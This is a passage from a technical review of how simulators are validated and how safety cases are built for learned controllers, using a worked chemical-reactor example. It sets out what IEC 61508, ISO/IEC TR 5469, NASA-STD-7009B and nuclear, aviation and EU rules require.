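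The simulator for the small control system, 100/(s+1), leaves out two lags, but it passes verification if the program solves that equation correctly. Its response to a step in the command is close enough to the plant's that it is valid for estimating how long the plant takes to reach a new level. It is not valid for choosing a controller's gain, because it does not reproduce the oscillation at a gain of 100.

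A learned policy is harder to verify, since nobody wrote down what command it should give for each reading. Engineers can verify a few properties, such as a limit on command size, but most of the evidence has to come from validation, meaning tests of whether the policy controls the plant well enough. If they run those tests on a simulator, they must validate the simulator first.

Credibility is the quality that leads people to trust a simulation's results. A NASA standard breaks it down into 11 factors, including the origin of the data, verification, validation and the independence of the reviewers. Each factor gets a level from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. The standard advises against combining the levels, so an excellent review cannot make up for poor validation.

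| Validation level | What the simulator must match | Share of the operating range checked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment, for all outputs | All of it |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs | A significant part |
| 2 | A similar system, for at least some important outputs | Some points |
| 1 | No measurements needed, but the model's assumptions must suit the problem | None |

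(Levels 2 to 4 also allow comparison with a more detailed simulation that meets the same level.)

A simulator can reach a high level and still omit a variable, because comparing it with a more detailed simulator cannot reveal an effect that both leave out. The minimum condition for a match is also weak, because the uncertainty ranges around the two results only have to overlap. If the readings one second after a step in the command are uncertain by 2 either way, the simulator's range is 61.2 to 65.2 and the plant's is 59.3 to 63.3, so the simulator without the lags would count as a match. Under the standard, each project is expected to set its own criteria, and a project that compared closed-loop responses would reject this simulator.

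The standard's "domain of validation" is the region that encloses all the points where the simulator matches the plant, but it can also include points where the simulator is wrong. A simulator that matches the plant at low and high flow may be wrong in between, for instance if a valve sticks halfway.

### A safety case for a chemical reactor

A safety case uses an argument to connect a claim to evidence. Suppose the claim is that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of runs, and the evidence is 300 runs without a failure. The argument must give reasons why those runs support the claim, for instance that they covered the conditions found in service and that nobody changed the policy between runs. Assessors often find that the argument is weak even when the evidence is sound.

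Take a reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. A learned policy sets the feed and the coolant flow, and normally keeps the temperature between 150 and 170 °C. If a separate thermometer reaches 190 °C, a trip stops the feed and opens the coolant valve fully. If the pressure rises anyway, a relief valve opens. The operator's main claim is that the vessel will rupture no more than once in 20,000 years, and the argument for it multiplies three numbers. The policy drives the reactor towards rupture at most once a year, the trip fails on at most one such occasion in 200, and the relief valve fails on at most one in 100:

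1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 ruptures a year

That calculation depends on seven smaller claims, and an omitted variable could defeat any of them.

| Claim | Evidence | Omission that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating envelope:** the policy runs only in conditions it trained for | Limits on temperature, feed strength and coolant temperature, with a handover to the old controller outside them | Catalyst age, if it affects the reaction but is not among the limits |
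| **Hazards:** the engineers have listed every way the policy could overheat the reactor | A hazard study by people who know the plant as well as the simulator | A side reaction that nobody knows about |
| **Simulator validity:** predictions are within 2 °C throughout the envelope | Replays of past runs, and small test signals | A lag in the coolant valve that slow commands do not reveal |
| **Test results:** dangerous rises happen at most once a year | Staged tests, then years of supervised operation | Anything constant during the tests, such as the supplier of the feed |
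| **Independent protection:** the trip and relief valve work whatever the policy does | Regular tests of both devices, and calculations of how fast gas can form | A side reaction that makes gas faster than the valve can release it |
| **Monitoring:** operators will notice if the plant stops matching the simulator | An alarm on the difference between predicted and measured temperature | An effect that appears only near the limit, too late for the alarm to help |
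| **Changes:** engineers retest after any change to the policy or plant | A change procedure, and a comparison of old and new commands on past readings | A change that nobody records, such as slow fouling of the cooling surfaces |

The safety case has to rely mainly on the protection claim. If the valve lag makes the policy oscillate, the trip should still stop the feed at 190 °C. The side reaction is worse because it undermines several claims at once. The hazard study and the simulator both omit it, and engineers who sized the relief valve from the same incomplete chemistry made the valve too small. Suppose the side reaction starts in one dangerous rise in 100 and neither device can cope with it. The vessel would then rupture about once a century, 200 times as often as the operator claimed.

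Chemists can look for side reactions by heating a few grams of the real mixture in a sealed instrument, well beyond any temperature the plant should reach. For this hazard, the test is more useful than thousands of extra simulated runs because it does not rely on a model of the chemistry.

The case also needs checking after the policy goes into service. It assumes one dangerous rise a year, which the operator can compare with the trip's log. If that rate were correct, the probability of two dangerous rises in the first month would be only about 0.3%, so an operator who saw two should take the policy out of service and rework the case.

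### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades a safety function, such as the reactor's trip, by its safety integrity level (SIL). The standard uses one scale for functions that act at most once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| SIL | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in frequent or continuous use |
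|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The reactor's trip may fail no more than once in 200 demands, so it needs SIL 2. Engineers can calculate how often relays and sensors wear out, but those calculations do not cover design mistakes. The standard calls the results of such mistakes systematic failures, and for each SIL it prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing to prevent them. An omitted variable causes systematic failures. For example, a policy trained without the valve lag will oscillate every time the same conditions recur.

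IEC 61511 applies the same levels to process plants, so it would normally govern this reactor. Like IEC 61508, it limits how much engineers may rely on an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard. They may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they count it as a layer of protection, they may not claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten. These limits apply equally to PID controllers and neural networks.

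IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) also sets requirements for the tools that engineers use to develop and test safety software, and a training simulator would plausibly count as one. But the main evidence the standard requires for a tool whose output ends up in the software is verification that the tool conforms to its specification. A simulator whose specification leaves out lags could pass, and the assessor would have to ask separately whether it matches the plant.

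The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third edition, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), a catalogue entry for its first part, lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) is a bundle of all the parts of IEC 61511, the standard for process plants. The bundle is dated June 2026, but the requirements in each part may be older.

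### Extending functional safety to AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, covers the use of AI in and around safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI by how it is used and by how well engineers can assure it.

At Usage Level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At Level B, engineers use it only to develop that system. At Level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at Level D, separation keeps it from having any effect. The reactor's policy is at Level C because it changes how often the trip has to act. The policy is easy to mistake for Level D because the trip has its own thermometer and wiring.

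AI belongs to Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. In Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The classification table contains no accepted way to use Class III AI at Levels A, B or C. Under the same table, AI can keep learning during operation only at Level D, which would exclude a reactor policy that adapts while controlling the plant.

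TR 5469 singles out reinforcement learning as difficult to test because engineers often cannot reliably determine the correct output. It suggests comparing the policy with a well-tested alternative, or redesigning the system to move the AI to Level C. The redesign helps only if the policy qualifies as Class II, since Class III has no accepted route at Level C either. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also warns that comparing AI systems built from the same training data is likely to leave gaps.

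The third edition of IEC 61508 will build on these classes. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of its first part, the standard will apply to Class I software, and to Class II only together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is not finished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists the third part of TS 22440, which contains the worked examples, as a committee draft whose voting period ended in April 2026. An engineer who wants to certify a learned safety function in October 2026 can therefore use the classification scheme, but the requirements are still incomplete.

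### Nuclear power and aviation

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does by itself. The hardest cases are those where a failure would be serious and a person has too little time to check the output. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as an example. Such AI must either work properly or have more robust systems to contain its failures.

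The paper states that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. The rest of the design may therefore have to provide the necessary integrity. The paper recommends putting the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unknown failures do no harm. In another example, an AI only advises on turbine maintenance. If it recommends too little, the turbine trips more often, which also trips the reactor and makes its protection system act more often than it should. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and each regulator may judge the same system differently.

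In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a set of data, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA therefore does not yet have specifications written for certifying a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

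### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a policy frozen after training. The Regulation excludes aircraft and some nuclear equipment.

The EU's AI Act originally applied its requirements for high-risk AI to machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply to machinery, so in principle manufacturers do not need a separate assessment under the Act. The European Commission must instead adopt further health and safety rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial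 Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The digital rights group EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that harm from AI does not fit neatly into product safety law.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety laws. The earlier date affects power grids, because the Act's list of stand-alone uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The later date could affect the reactor, because the original Act listed pressure equipment among the products covered by its high-risk requirements.

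IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* reports that AI used only to optimise performance does not automatically qualify as a safety component. A manufacturer could describe the reactor's policy as performance optimisation, since it saves energy and the trip provides the safety. But the policy also affects how often the trip has to act, so the hazard study should cover it whatever its legal category. For industrial AI without harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take the state of science into account.

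### How the documents treat the simulation gap

NASA's standard and TR 5469 address the gap most directly. TR 5469 recommends assessing the risks of the simulator itself, including what is inaccurate or missing, and providing evidence that its results correlate with the real world. It also recommends physical tests to uncover unknown problems, and notes that simulation struggles to reproduce the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops, which is the fault in the small control system. Neither document sets a maximum error. NASA's standard leaves the criteria to each project, and TR 5469 asks engineers to justify their own tolerance.

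| Document | Status in October 2026 | Treatment of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B | In use for NASA's own projects | Direct: levels of validation against the real system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, but only informative | Direct: advice on validating simulators and on physical tests |
| Joint nuclear paper | Published, not binding | Brief: warns that AI may perform differently in tests and in service |
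| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | In use | Left to the assessor |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposal, without reinforcement learning | No specifications yet for policies trained in simulators |
| EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Applying in stages from 2027 | Left to technical standards and the assessor |

NASA (2026) has since added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard.

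### Should a learned controller count towards safety?

Some engineers hold that a learned controller should carry no safety function and that independent protection should support the whole safety claim. They point out that nobody can yet calculate how often a network will fail, whereas a trip with one thermometer and one valve is simple enough to test thoroughly. This approach also lets engineers improve the policy by retraining it without reopening the case for the trip, provided the new policy does not make the trip act more often or push the plant into a state the trip cannot handle. The joint nuclear paper leans this way but says that better methods may eventually justify relying on AI.

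The approach works poorly where the plant has no simple safe state, as with an aircraft in flight or the tallest TCV plasma. A backup controller can take over, but it needs the same kind of evidence as any other controller.

Some engineers would give a learned controller partial credit in a safety case if it passes checks designed for learning systems. These include tests against real data, statistical limits on its errors, and monitors that detect unfamiliar readings. Class II in TR 5469 allows for this. These engineers also argue that refusing all credit can sacrifice safety benefits. On the DIII-D tokamak, for example, a network predicts tearing modes before they form, so the controller can try to prevent them, while a conventional trip could only react to them.

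The table shows the effect the credit would have for the reactor, with the relief valve and the target of one rupture in 20,000 years unchanged.

| Rate at which the policy causes dangerous rises | How often the trip may fail | SIL of the trip | Years without a dangerous rise needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 time in 200 | 2 | 3 |
| Once in 10 years | 1 time in 20 | 1 | 30 |
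| Once in 100 years | 1 time in 2 | None | 300 |

(Years of operation for 95% confidence.)

Ten identical reactors could accumulate 30 years of operation in three years, so a modest amount of credit is achievable. The credit in the last row is not achievable, and an ordinary control system could not claim it anyway because of the limit of one dangerous failure in about 11 years.

An omitted variable can invalidate partial credit without warning. Suppose the operator accepts a rate of once in ten years and installs a SIL 1 trip, but a new impurity in the feed raises the true rate to once a year. The vessel would then rupture about once in 2,000 years, ten times as often as intended. By taking the credit, the operator has given up part of the protection against the kind of error that the simulator and the tests are most likely to miss.

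Even the stricter approach relies partly on the policy, because a SIL 2 trip is sufficient only if dangerous rises happen no more than once a year. If the policy caused one every day, the trip would have to fail no more than about once in 73,000 demands. Instead of trusting the policy to keep the rate low, the operator can limit it with a rule that after one unexplained trip, the old controller runs the reactor until engineers have found the cause. This works whatever the simulator left out, as long as the trip can handle the event.

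The stricter approach seems better for a plant like this reactor. Refusing the controller credit means buying a SIL 2 trip instead of a SIL 1 trip, but the extra cost is small compared with that of a ruptured vessel. Where no trip can make the plant safe, the safety case has to give the controller some credit, and the evidence for it should come mainly from the real plant, starting at energies where a failure would do little harm.
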